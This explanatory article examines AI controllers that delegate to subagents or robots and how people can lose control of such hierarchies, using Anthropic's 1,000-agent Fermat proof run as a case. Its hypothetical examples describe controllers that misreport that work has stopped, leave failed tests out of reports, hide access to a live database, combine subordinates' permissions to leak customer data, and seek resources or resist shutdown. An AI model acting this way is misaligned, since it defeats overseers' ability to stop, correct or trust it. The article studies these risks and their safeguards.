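# AI systems that command other AI agents or robots, and the risk of losing control

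## What it means for one AI to command others

Some AI systems now give orders to other AI systems. A person states a goal, and one system splits it into parts, hands the parts to other agents or to robots, and combines the results. The person deals mostly with the system at the top and may never look at the ones below it. The literatures on the risks of advanced AI and on autonomous weapons both address whether people keep control of such an arrangement.

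### Agents and controllers

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line, through ordinary software that carries out the instructions in the model's output and returns the results to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes agents as systems that pursue goals, often typed by a user in plain language, with much less human help than earlier AI needed. The first edition (2025) already listed "delegating tasks to other agents" among the things an agent might do.

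A controller is an AI system that gives tasks to other agents or robots, which are called its subordinates. These terms are not yet standard, and product manuals and research papers also call the controller an orchestrator, lead or manager, and the subordinates subagents, helpers or workers.

By late 2026, programmers can turn on such a hierarchy in a settings file. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Anthropic's programming tool delegates to other agents that research, debug and build in parallel. OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, also has subagents. Anthropic has put 999 agents under a single lead to prove a famous theorem. Drones are a less settled case. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that the US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that take direction from a fighter pilot. The Pentagon also wants software that would let one person command a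 group of drones.

### The task and the authority

People who give an agent a job can easily give it power too without noticing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation includes assigning responsibility and authority as well as cutting a job into pieces. Authority is what an agent may do, decide, spend or order. Suppose two agents are each given the task "fill the shop's database with a thousand fake orders, so that we can test it". If one can write only to a copy of the database and the other can write to the live one, the second has more authority and could wreck a day's business, even though their task is the same.

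Bengio and colleagues also distinguish access (the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world) from permissions (the actions someone has authorised it to take). The difference matters in practice because an agent may hold a password that nobody meant it to use.

In OpenAI's Codex, a developer sets an agent's task and its authority in separate fields of a settings file. One field holds the agent's instructions, and the other sets its "sandbox mode", which limits what it can change on the computer. An agent assigned to explore code can therefore be made read-only, whatever its instructions are. If the developer leaves the sandbox field empty, the subordinate inherits the setting of the session that started it, according to *Subagents*, a page of the Codex manual, so it gets tighter limits than its controller only if someone sets them.

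### A small tree

Suppose an engineer at an online shop tells a controller to find out why the checkout page is slow and fix it. The controller has three subordinates: one reads the code, one writes the repair and one tests it. The tester needs a realistic database, so it starts its own subordinate, which fills a copy of the database with fake orders. Five agents are now working for one person, and the tester is both a subordinate and a controller.

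A delegation chain is the line of handovers from a person down to the agent that acts, and its depth is the number of handovers in it. The longest chain here runs from the engineer to the controller, then to the tester, then to the database agent, so its depth is three. The chain that ends at the code reader has a depth of two. Span is the number of subordinates directly under one person or controller. The controller has a span of three and the tester a span of one. The engineer's span is also one, and the arrangement is attractive because she has to talk to only one of the five agents at work.

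Depth and span trade off against each other. If every controller has a span of *s* and every chain has a depth of *d*, the number of agents is 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*^(*d*−1). A thousand agents at the bottom can all report to one controller, which gives a depth of two and a span of 1,000. If each controller has only ten subordinates instead, the depth is four and the total is 1,111 agents. The person's instruction then passes through three AI controllers, each of which could reword it, before it reaches an agent that does the work.

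Management theorists have long asked how many workers one manager can handle. Tomašev and colleagues apply the question to AI, asking how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, and in their view no single number is possible, because the answer depends on the goal, the field and the consequences of a mistake.

Toolmakers do set numerical limits. OpenAI publishes a sample Codex configuration for reviewing changes to a program, in which one agent maps the code, another looks for errors and security risks, and a third checks documentation. It caps the number of agents open at once at six and the nesting depth at one. Codex counts the top session as level zero, so the controller can start subordinates, but they can't start any of their own. Under that setting, the shop's tester would have had to fill the database itself.

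### Equals, scripts and planners

Agents can also work together without anyone in command. Tomašev and colleagues contrast the hierarchical case, in which an orchestrator delegates to a subagent, with a network of peers. Anthropic's first attempt to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line came close to a network of peers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains that dozens of agents shared a graph that linked each statement still to be proved to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement, and an agent looking for work could check the graph for pieces that were ready. A human researcher gave direction. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Depth and span are of little use for describing such a group,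 because the agents took their jobs from a shared list.

It matters a good deal whether a controller follows a script or makes its own plans. A script might send each of 500 customer complaints to a separate agent and collect 500 summaries, and anyone who can read the script knows beforehand which orders it will give. A planning controller decides during the run how many subordinates to use and what each should do, so nobody can read its plan in advance. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* similarly distinguishes workflows, in which "predefined code paths" direct the AI, from agents, which control their own decisions as results come in.

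In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues described how existing systems split up and hand out work as "hard-coded and highly constrained". That was changing even in ordinary products. In one delegation mode, Codex starts subagents only when the user's prompt asks for them. In June, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described a new "proactive" mode, in which Codex may start them whenever it determines that delegation would be useful. A user who chooses this mode no longer decides whether there will be a hierarchy, although the caps on its number of subagents and depth still apply and every subagent inherits the parent session's limits.

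### Where the human stands

Writers on oversight usually describe the human's position relative to a "loop", a cycle of decision and action. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, traces the phrase to a 1965 NASA review of artificial intelligence, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, the campaign group, sorted weapons into three kinds, and its scheme applies to other machines with little change. With a human *in* the loop, an action happens only after a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, it happens unless a person stops it. With the human *out of* the loop, the system acts without any human input.

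The first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the engineer goes to lunch, a system that needs her approval waits, while one she only supervises carries on.

DiNapoli thinks the US military should drop these terms. His best argument is that whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on where one draws the loop. If the loop is all of driving, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in it, because the driver still steers. If the loop is only keeping a distance from the car ahead, the driver is on it, watching. The same problem arises, with higher stakes, for the Air Force's planned drone wingmen. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, compared the pilot to someone "calling plays" for a formation of uncrewed aircraft. Some would put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the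 initial order as out of it. Human Rights Watch (2013) itself counts some weapons as fully autonomous even though they "technically" have a human on the loop.

A tree of agents makes this worse because it contains many loops. Suppose the engineer approves the controller's plan before work begins, watches the three subordinates on a screen with a stop button, and doesn't know the database agent exists. She is in the loop for the plan, on the loop for the repair, and out of the loop for whatever happens to the database. A company could truthfully advertise this system as having a human in the loop. The terms are still usable for individual actions, but a claim about a whole hierarchy needs to specify which actions the person approved.

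### Losing control, actively or passively

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for grave cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The broader definition is more useful for hierarchies once the ability to stop the system is added, so that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop what the agents do. This definition allows for degrees of lost control, and Uuk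 and colleagues cite a scale that runs from "deviation", through severe harm that can be interrupted, to severe harm that is hard to interrupt.

The 2025 report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding their actions or making themselves hard to shut down. In the shop's tree, the engineer might order all work to stop, and the controller might report that it has stopped while the database agent carries on. Or the controller might tell the tester to leave failed tests out of its reports. The problem could also start at the bottom of the tree. If the database agent got into the live database and hid this from the tester, neither the controller nor the engineer would know.

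In the passive form, people hand over decisions and stop overseeing them without any agent resisting. This happens either because the decisions have become too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the system and nobody requires them to check. In the first week the engineer reads every test result. After three months she reads only the controller's summary, and later she approves the summary without reading it, since it has never been wrong. She may want to look more closely, but forty changes a day now go into code that no one at the shop wrote. The stop button still works, but she can't tell when to press it. The 2025 report adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose to, and a shop whose rivals ship forty changes a day will face that pressure.

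Researchers have studied active loss of control far more than passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues cover only the active form in their chapter on the subject. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of the active form and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. Their rating describes the quality of the studies, not a probability, and it rests on systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. Their review excluded passive loss of control, as well as cases in which a system acts without waiting for a command, based on what it believes people would approve of. This omission matters for hierarchies of agents, because people set up a controller so that it will make decisions for them.

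## Why an AI in command can raise or lower the risk

Putting an AI system in charge of other agents can raise or lower the risk that people lose control. Most of the arguments that it raises the risk are older than AI agents, and several come from the economics of firms and the study of weapons accidents. Some of them are much weaker if people take easy precautions.

### Meaning lost between agents

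An instruction can change as it passes through several agents. If each handover has a 98% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance that four handovers all preserve it is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so roughly one instruction in thirteen reaches the last agent with its meaning changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula. If each handover loses a share ε of what the person intended, *k* handovers lose 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. At 3% per handover, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%.

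If a check at each handover catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per handover falls from 2% to 0.4%. The chance that all four handovers are faithful then rises to about 0.98, roughly the same as for a single unchecked handover.

The formula applies one constant rate of loss to the whole message, but real messages lose some parts much faster than others. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in business workflows, tracked a manager's message as agents summarised it for one another. At the first handover, 137 of 146 summaries dropped the manager's expression of doubt. The scope of the task hardly changed, with drift of at most 3.3% at any handover. A chain of agents can apparently pass on a task reliably while losing how sure anyone was about it. This is bad for control, because doubt often makes an agent stop and ask.

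Prohibitions can also weaken when agents summarize them for one another. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI reviewer examine an office task and spot a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A second step turned the review into a handover note, and another agent acted on the note without seeing the full rules. When the researchers passed the stop condition along directly, it remained binding every time and the last agent never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, the condition was no longer binding in 97.2% of cases, and the last agent took a forbidden action in 31.9%. The compressed note could still mention the missing approval, but as a formality to sort out later.

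The researchers designed the handovers to test particular ways of going wrong, and they set up the last agent to trust the note and not to treat caveats as obstacles, so those percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary office software. More usefully, a small change repaired the damage. Working from 64 base notes, agents took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time, and when the researchers put the full stop condition back into the same notes, the figure fell to zero. In a related test, a "stop" label was enough by itself, whereas naming the missing approval without the label left the rate at 73.4%. The remedy is therefore to copy the binding parts of an instruction down the chain unchanged, instead of letting each agent reword them, so that the 0.98s no longer multiply for those parts.

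Information can also be lost when subordinates report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which studies AI search systems, describes a controller that sent a subordinate to the World Bank's website for GDP growth figures. The subordinate couldn't open the page because the site blocks bots. Unless a subordinate explicitly reports such a failure, the controller may never learn of it.

Some failed handovers don't increase the risk of losing control. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark for agents with specialised office roles, found that delegating agents repeatedly left out something the next agent needed. The next agent then asked for clarification or stalled, and stalling inconveniences the company but doesn't endanger anyone.

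### One mistake, a hundred agents

Suppose one controller directs 100 subordinates and gives a wrong order in 1% of rounds, causing all 100 to fail together. If each subordinate instead has its own independent controller with the same error rate, the expected number of failures is still one per round. About 63% of rounds then contain at least one failure, compared with 1% under the single controller, but ten or more subordinates fail at once in fewer than one round in ten million. The probability that all 100 fail together drops from 1% to 10⁻²⁰⁰.

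A shared fault is one error that reaches many agents at once because they have the same controller, model or data. Whether it is worse than scattered failures depends on how the harm adds up. If each agent handles one refund, a hundred wrong refunds cost a hundred times as much as one, so shared and scattered faults are equally bad on average. If each agent runs a warehouse, a shared fault is worse because it can shut down every warehouse at once, leaving none to cover for the others.

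A company can reduce the risk of a mass failure by splitting command among many controllers, but these will often be copies of the same model, so their errors are not independent. Suppose half of that 1% error rate comes from situations that fool every copy, and the other half from random slips. If all the copies face the same situation, they all fail together once in 200 rounds, so splitting up the command only halves the risk of a mass failure.

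Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, made a similar point about weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He observed that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon. Soldiers make plenty of mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way. In one of his examples, which involves no AI, eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing had not found the flaw.

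People tend to notice a shared fault sooner than an isolated one. A hundred bad refunds bring phone calls the same afternoon, while one bad refund among a hundred good ones can go unnoticed for months. A shared fault is also easier to fix, because correcting the controller corrects every agent it commands. Neither advantage helps much if the first round of errors does irreversible damage.

### Damage before anyone can step in

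Scharre's main concept is damage potential, the amount of harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on how large its warhead is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to step in.

He compares several anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys radars by crashing into them, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the HARM is unlikely to come across that radar in its short flight, but the Harpy has hours in which to find it. Each of these weapons can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and didn't need approval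 to attack could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone had to ask a person before each attack, one missile might hit a wrong target, but the person could then refuse further attacks.

Scharre compares weapons with and without human approval, but the comparison extends easily to an AI in command. The damage is roughly the number of subordinates, times the harmful actions each takes per minute, times the harm per action, times the minutes until somebody stops them. If one agent takes one harmful action a minute and a person needs ten minutes to notice and react, the total is ten harmful actions. With 100 subordinates it is 1,000, and the person would have to notice and react within six seconds to hold it to ten.

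People rarely react that fast, because they first have to work out what is wrong. Scharre gives the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A pressure valve stuck open, and the light that should have shown its position also failed. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve in a control room with some 2,000 alarms.

They can, however, limit the damage without getting faster. An online shop can cap the refunds that all its agents together may issue in an hour, or make the agents work on a copy of the database, so that the six seconds matter much less. Scharre also acknowledges that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one. An AI controller could well be safer than a human manager under ordinary conditions but much more dangerous when something goes wrong.

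### A controller with aims of its own

The controller's mistakes so far have been honest ones, but researchers in AI control study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm even if the systems have aims their developers did not intend. Uuk and colleagues distinguish control from alignment. An aligned system stays controllable because it pursues the objectives its developers intend, but sufficient safety measures might also keep a misaligned system under control. Anyone designing those measures has to consider what the system could do, whatever its aims.

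A controller's power includes everything its subordinates could do on its orders. Suppose the shop's controller can neither read customer records nor send email, but one of its subordinates can read the records and another can send email. The controller can order the first to fetch the customer list and the second to send it to a stranger, and each order may look routine. The controller's own permissions therefore show almost nothing about its power, which depends on the combined permissions of every agent below it and on what those agents could do together.

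A controller with unintended aims might also have a reason to start more subordinates. Uuk and colleagues set out a theory that an agent with almost any goal will tend to seek resources and try to keep people from switching it off or correcting it, because both make the goal easier to reach. Extra workers are an obvious resource for a system that can create them.

The evidence that controllers have such aims is thin. Uuk and colleagues graded eight properties, and strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but they rated it only "weakly plausible". One reason is that the models may have been matching patterns in an artificial prompt rather than deceiving anyone in pursuit of a goal. AI control can still be worthwhile if such aims are unlikely because, like insurance, its value depends as much on the size of the possible loss as on its likelihood.

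The argument assumes that subordinates obey. An agent ordered to send customer data to a stranger might refuse or alert someone. This protection is most useful when the subordinates differ from the controller, since copies of the same model may share its flaws. Restricting the subordinates' permissions is more reliable. If a controller has a hundred subordinates that can only read files, it can learn a lot through them but can't use them to change anything.

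### The supervisor's report

A controller also decides much of what the people above it hear. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of this problem in human organisations. His hierarchy has three levels: a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle, and an agent who does the work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working-paper version, illustrates the model with a factory. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner can see only that a batch has arrived. A production engineer inspects a sample, estimates how many pieces are faulty, and reports to the owner, but he can forge the evidence and report fewer.

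If the owner can see every payment in the firm, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever he reports. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can use his reports to reward the worker for quality.

The solution fails if the engineer and the worker can make a private deal. Suppose the owner pays 100 for a batch and deducts 10 for each fault the engineer reports. If the engineer finds four faults, an honest report brings in 60 and a report of no faults brings in 100, so the two men can share the extra 40 if he hides the faults. In Tirole's factory, this makes the engineer useless. No payment from the owner will get the truth out of him, so the owner would do better not to hire him.

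Tirole says this is an extreme case. If the owner can observe something else related to quality, such as customer returns, he can tie the engineer's pay to that, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict with the worker. But Tirole thinks the basic problem is real. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their employees, which made it very hard to get information from them about their shops.

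In Tirole's model, the bribe matters only because it gives the supervisor and the worker the same interest in a favorable report. AI agents aren't known to take bribes, but they might share that interest from the start. If developers score a controller on whether its team finishes the job, a report that leaves out failed tests benefits the whole team. The analogy is loose, because Tirole's results depend on wages and on attitudes to risk that have no clear counterpart in software. His remedies apply better to AI. Developers can avoid rewarding a controller for good news, and people can check some of the work themselves, which may be easier than in a factory because software can log each action. If they give the checking to another AI, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes often happens in agent chains, they add another supervisor whose report they need to trust.

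### Pressure to stop checking

Competition already pushes people to skip checks, as at the shop whose rivals ship forty changes a day, and a hierarchy of agents makes skipping them more profitable. Reading everything a single agent produces takes one person fairly little time, but a person who reads everything from a hundred agents run by a controller becomes the slowest part of the business. A rival who reads only the controller's summary will deliver far sooner.

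*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. Giving an agent more of it encourages initiative, but the principal loses control. An engineer who approves the controller's summaries without reading them keeps her formal authority, but real authority has passed to the controller because she no longer knows enough to overrule it.

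*EAIR* includes a small test of the effect of time pressure. In 30 runs under the usual time pressure, the agents sent 21 emails to customers, nine of which contained distorted information. Without time pressure, only five emails were distorted, but the agents sent only 13 in all. A business racing its competitors would be reluctant to make that trade. However, a different rule for merging information also reduced the distorted emails to five, and the agents still sent 21 in all. These numbers are rough, with only 30 runs per condition, but they suggest that competition mainly threatens checks that slow the work down.

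Competition also discourages some mistakes. A shop whose checkout page keeps breaking loses customers, so its managers will soon start reading test results again. The pressure to stop checking is most dangerous where the harm from mistakes appears late or falls on people outside the company.

### What a single commander makes easier

A hundred agents that can all talk to one another form 4,950 pairs, and a person tracing a bad decision may have to search the messages between any of them. If the agents talk only to a controller, there are 100 channels, and a person can inspect and stop all the traffic at the controller. This is an advantage because human attention is limited.

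Whether an AI in command lowers the risk depends on two conditions that engineers have to build in. The agents must be able to communicate only through the controller, and stopping the controller must stop everything below it. Scharre notes that an operator who discovers a fault in the Harpy can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. An agent that already has its orders could likewise carry on after its controller has shut down.

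A hierarchy also makes it natural to give subordinates less authority than their controller has. An agent assigned to read code needs only that permission, whereas in a group of equals where any agent may pick up any job, each one needs access to nearly everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this narrowing of permissions as the known remedy for losses along a chain, because the loss at the bottom then can't exceed the scope that the person granted at the first handover. The protection therefore depends on how small that scope was. Software also has to enforce the limit, since telling subordinates to be careful doesn't reduce their permissions. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark on this problem, points out that existing safety tests concentrate on attacks and harmful inputs, and don't check whether ordinary, well-meant delegation preserves the authority a user granted.

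Responsibility can also be clearer. In a strict tree, each agent takes orders from only one place, so an investigator can trace any action back to a person. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) argues that responsibility at the top may still be complicated. One party may hold the right to withdraw an agent's authority while another has the power to switch it off, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. At a minimum, Ferreira requires every agent to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down.

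Members of a hierarchy can also leave a problem for someone else to solve. Sun and colleagues tested handover notes that left a missing approval for another owner to handle. After receiving those notes, agents took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs, about twice the rate for repeated compression.

The last advantage is that a controller can give two subordinates the same job and compare their reports. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, both miss only 4%. Two copies of one model do worse because they share blind spots. Suppose each copy also misses 20% of faults, but every copy misses the same 10% and the rest of its misses are random. Two copies then both miss about 11%, and no number of copies will get below 10%. (The 80% check on handovers has the same weakness if the checker is a copy of the agent it checks.) Comparison helps mainly when the reviewers differ, for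 instance when one is a person or an ordinary program that runs the tests. Rephrasing the question doesn't help much either. In *Lost in Delegation*, models sometimes rephrased earlier queries and got little new information, and they did so more often when they delegated than when they worked alone.

### Enough possible responses

Both sets of arguments are right some of the time. Which one applies depends largely on whether the people at the top can see what is happening and do something useful about it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, provide a way to work this out. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they think it has four requirements:

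- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is going on, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again.
- They need enough possible responses to cope with whatever comes up.
- Anyone or anything that works for them must have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its work.

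The requirement for enough responses comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety in 1956. A heating system fails in a blizzard if it can't produce enough heat. It also fails if its thermostat takes the temperature once a year, however powerful the boiler. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is capable of from what it will actually do. In 2014 Switzerland had the planes to respond to an incident, but its air force operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, the country had to call on the French and the Italians.

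In a hierarchy of agents the requirement applies twice. The AI controller needs enough responses to manage its subordinates and the problems they run into, and the person needs enough responses to manage the controller. People build hierarchies to meet the controller's need. A missile-defence system that can shoot down any one missile may still fail against 1,000 at once, and a controller with a large team is one way to handle that many problems at the same time. But adding subordinates doesn't give the person any more responses. The shop's engineer has the same stop button whether the controller runs five agents or five hundred. She can let everything run or stop everything, and if stopping everything means closing the shop on the busiest day of the year, in practice she can only let it run.

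The engineer doesn't need to direct every agent. Chin and colleagues compare the situation to a shepherd who controls a flock through a dog, without controlling each sheep. An AI controller can fill the dog's role, but the shepherd can also see the sheep himself and give the dog more than one command. The engineer is in a similar position if she gets some information about the subordinates that hasn't passed through the controller, and if she can pause one branch of the tree, withdraw one permission or undo the last hour's work. If her commands also reach the lowest-level agents before much damage has built up, the case for a single commander is strong. If she has only the controller's summary and a stop button she is afraid to press, Tirole's engineer and Scharre's drone are better comparisons.

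Whoever builds a controller with good sensing and a choice of commands must still decide how much freedom to give it. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of responses a subordinate has and how closely its behaviour fits the goals of whoever is in charge. Rules that keep its behaviour close to those goals often take away some of its ways of dealing with surprises. In their example, a delivery company's driver takes the truck over the state line and steals the parcels. The driver, not the company, is in control throughout. The company could have prevented the theft by fixing every turn of the route in advance, but then a closed road would have stopped the delivery.

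An AI controller that can start new agents, move them between jobs and change the plan partway through has a great deal of freedom. That freedom is probably worth having for work that people can inspect and reverse, such as unreleased code. For payments and weapons, where one bad order may be irreversible, it makes more sense to accept a controller that sometimes gets stuck and has to ask a person.

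## A planned hierarchy of 1,000 agents at Anthropic

In an experiment published in November 2026, Anthropic put one AI agent in charge of 999 others and gave them the task of proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents had to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of Anthropic's agents had already done this in a run the company published in September. Martin calls the repeat a "toy experiment". Its designers chose the hierarchy, the tools and the safeguards in advance, whereas the hierarchy among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was unplanned.

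### One lead, 999 helpers

The agents received 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also got a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions they needed, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in the first run. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access. Each had a command line, a file editor and a private branch of the code, and could propose merging its work into the main branch, where a program graded it. All 1,000 agents shared one database.

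The separate sandboxes solved a safety problem and also kept the agents from overloading a shared machine. When the researchers had put 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk or processor.

The prompt specified only the roles. The lead was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. No researcher steered the team, but the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

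### How much did the lead direct?

The hierarchy had two levels, with one lead over 999 helpers. The run took 28.7 hours, so a lead that dealt with its helpers one at a time would have had about 1.7 minutes for each. A model can write hundreds of assignments into a table with one command, but 1.7 minutes leaves little time to read what each helper sends back.

The database offered a way around this. The agents used it to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, much as the agents in the first run picked pieces off a shared graph. The lead may therefore have mostly posted tasks for helpers to claim, rather than giving them orders. The run shows that 1,000 agents can finish a large job under this arrangement, but it is weak evidence that one AI can closely direct 999 others.

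Judging by the tools that Martin lists, the lead also had no more authority than its helpers. The 999 helpers had the same tools as the lead, so they gave it much more labour but no new kind of access. It therefore couldn't combine their permissions to do something it couldn't do alone, which is one worry about controllers. The shared database was more vulnerable, since a misleading note in it could reach every agent.

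### Software in the loop

A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A second monitor reviewed all the team's actions, but not in real time. Anthropic probably used a classifier instead of a human in the loop because a person could not have kept up. If each agent took one action a minute, the team would take about 1.7 million actions in 28.7 hours. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 100 days, working around the clock, to review them all.

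Each sandbox had only one connection to the outside, a pipe to a gateway. The gateway passed on the agents' requests to the database, the code repository, and the AI model itself. Engineers could inspect all the traffic in one place, and closing the gateway would cut off all 1,000 agents from the model at once. These are the main advantages of having a single commander, and Anthropic got them from ordinary software without relying on the lead agent to obey.

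Anthropic had recent reasons for using several layers of defence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes earlier tests in which Claude was supposed to be offline but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company responded with real-time monitoring and hardened sandboxes. However, the Fermat run was a fairly undemanding test of such defences. The agents had little to gain from breaking out, because they had a legitimate way to succeed and a program graded their submissions.

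### Faster, shorter and hard to compare

| | Published September 2026 | Published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | shared graph of statements, some human direction | lead and helpers, shared database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens (units of text the model writes) | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
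| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The second run was about nine times as fast. 凤凰网's *全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the public price as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the second run's output would cost a customer about $80,000, not including any charge for the text the agents read.

The second team also had a newer model, a list of milestones, 47 finished lemmas and far more agents, so the hierarchy can't be credited with all of the speedup. If "dozens" means about 50, Anthropic used 20 times as many agents to go nine times as fast. *AI30小时搞定费马大定理形式化，学数学还有用吗？*, a post by the Chinese blogger 拆机笔记 (2026), gives a more useful comparison. It reports secondhand that 1,000 agents running an older model, Claude Opus 5.5, finished 26% of the work in 18 hours and then more or less stalled. If that is right, the model mattered a great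 deal, and using 1,000 agents could not make up for a weaker one.

Working without a researcher was also a smaller step than it sounds. According to Anthropic, the human contribution to the mathematics in the first run was limited to occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Coordination was the bigger difficulty at that time. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, the platform that kept the shared graph. By November a general-purpose database was enough to coordinate them.

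### Why nobody had to trust the agents

The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the first run, reports that they usually reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma.

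Their forecasts were poor too. One step labelled "weeks" took two hours and 16 minutes, while a lemma labelled "days" turned out to need a theorem that the project rated at months. Anyone who used these estimates to schedule supervision would have checked on the work at the wrong times.

When Prove2Me marked the theorem proved, a team member asked in the chat whether the whole thing was formalized. An agent answered that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming that the smaller statements it relied on were true. The agent's answer was careful, but Claude chose most of the published excerpts itself, so they are a poor guide to how often its agents were this careful.

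Fortunately, the team didn't have to rely much on the agent's honesty. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single project that would fail if any step was missing. Two outside programs then checked the result. One confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and the other, an independently written version of Lean's core checker, accepted every part of the proof. Unlike the owner in Tirole's factory, who needs the engineer because he can't inspect the pieces himself, the team could test every piece by machine and would have caught a false report in about a day.

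### When the goal is "polish"

Lean can check a proof, but a person still has to make sure that the statement being proved is the right one. For Fermat's Last Theorem that means reading one line, but most work has no one-line statement to check. An engineer at Anthropic also had more than 1,000 subagents spend eight days building a prototype operating system, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese article on Fable 5.2. Anyone can confirm in a minute that the system starts up on a laptop, but finding out whether it is secure would take much longer.

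The same article describes a test by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, in which no program could check whether the agents had met the goal. He had Fable 5.2 direct a large group of agents that built three-dimensional worlds in code. They made 328 in two days, but the quality varied and the teams repeated one another's ideas. Three teams built a cyclone of animals, using reindeer, manta rays and storks. Mollick told the agents to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had.

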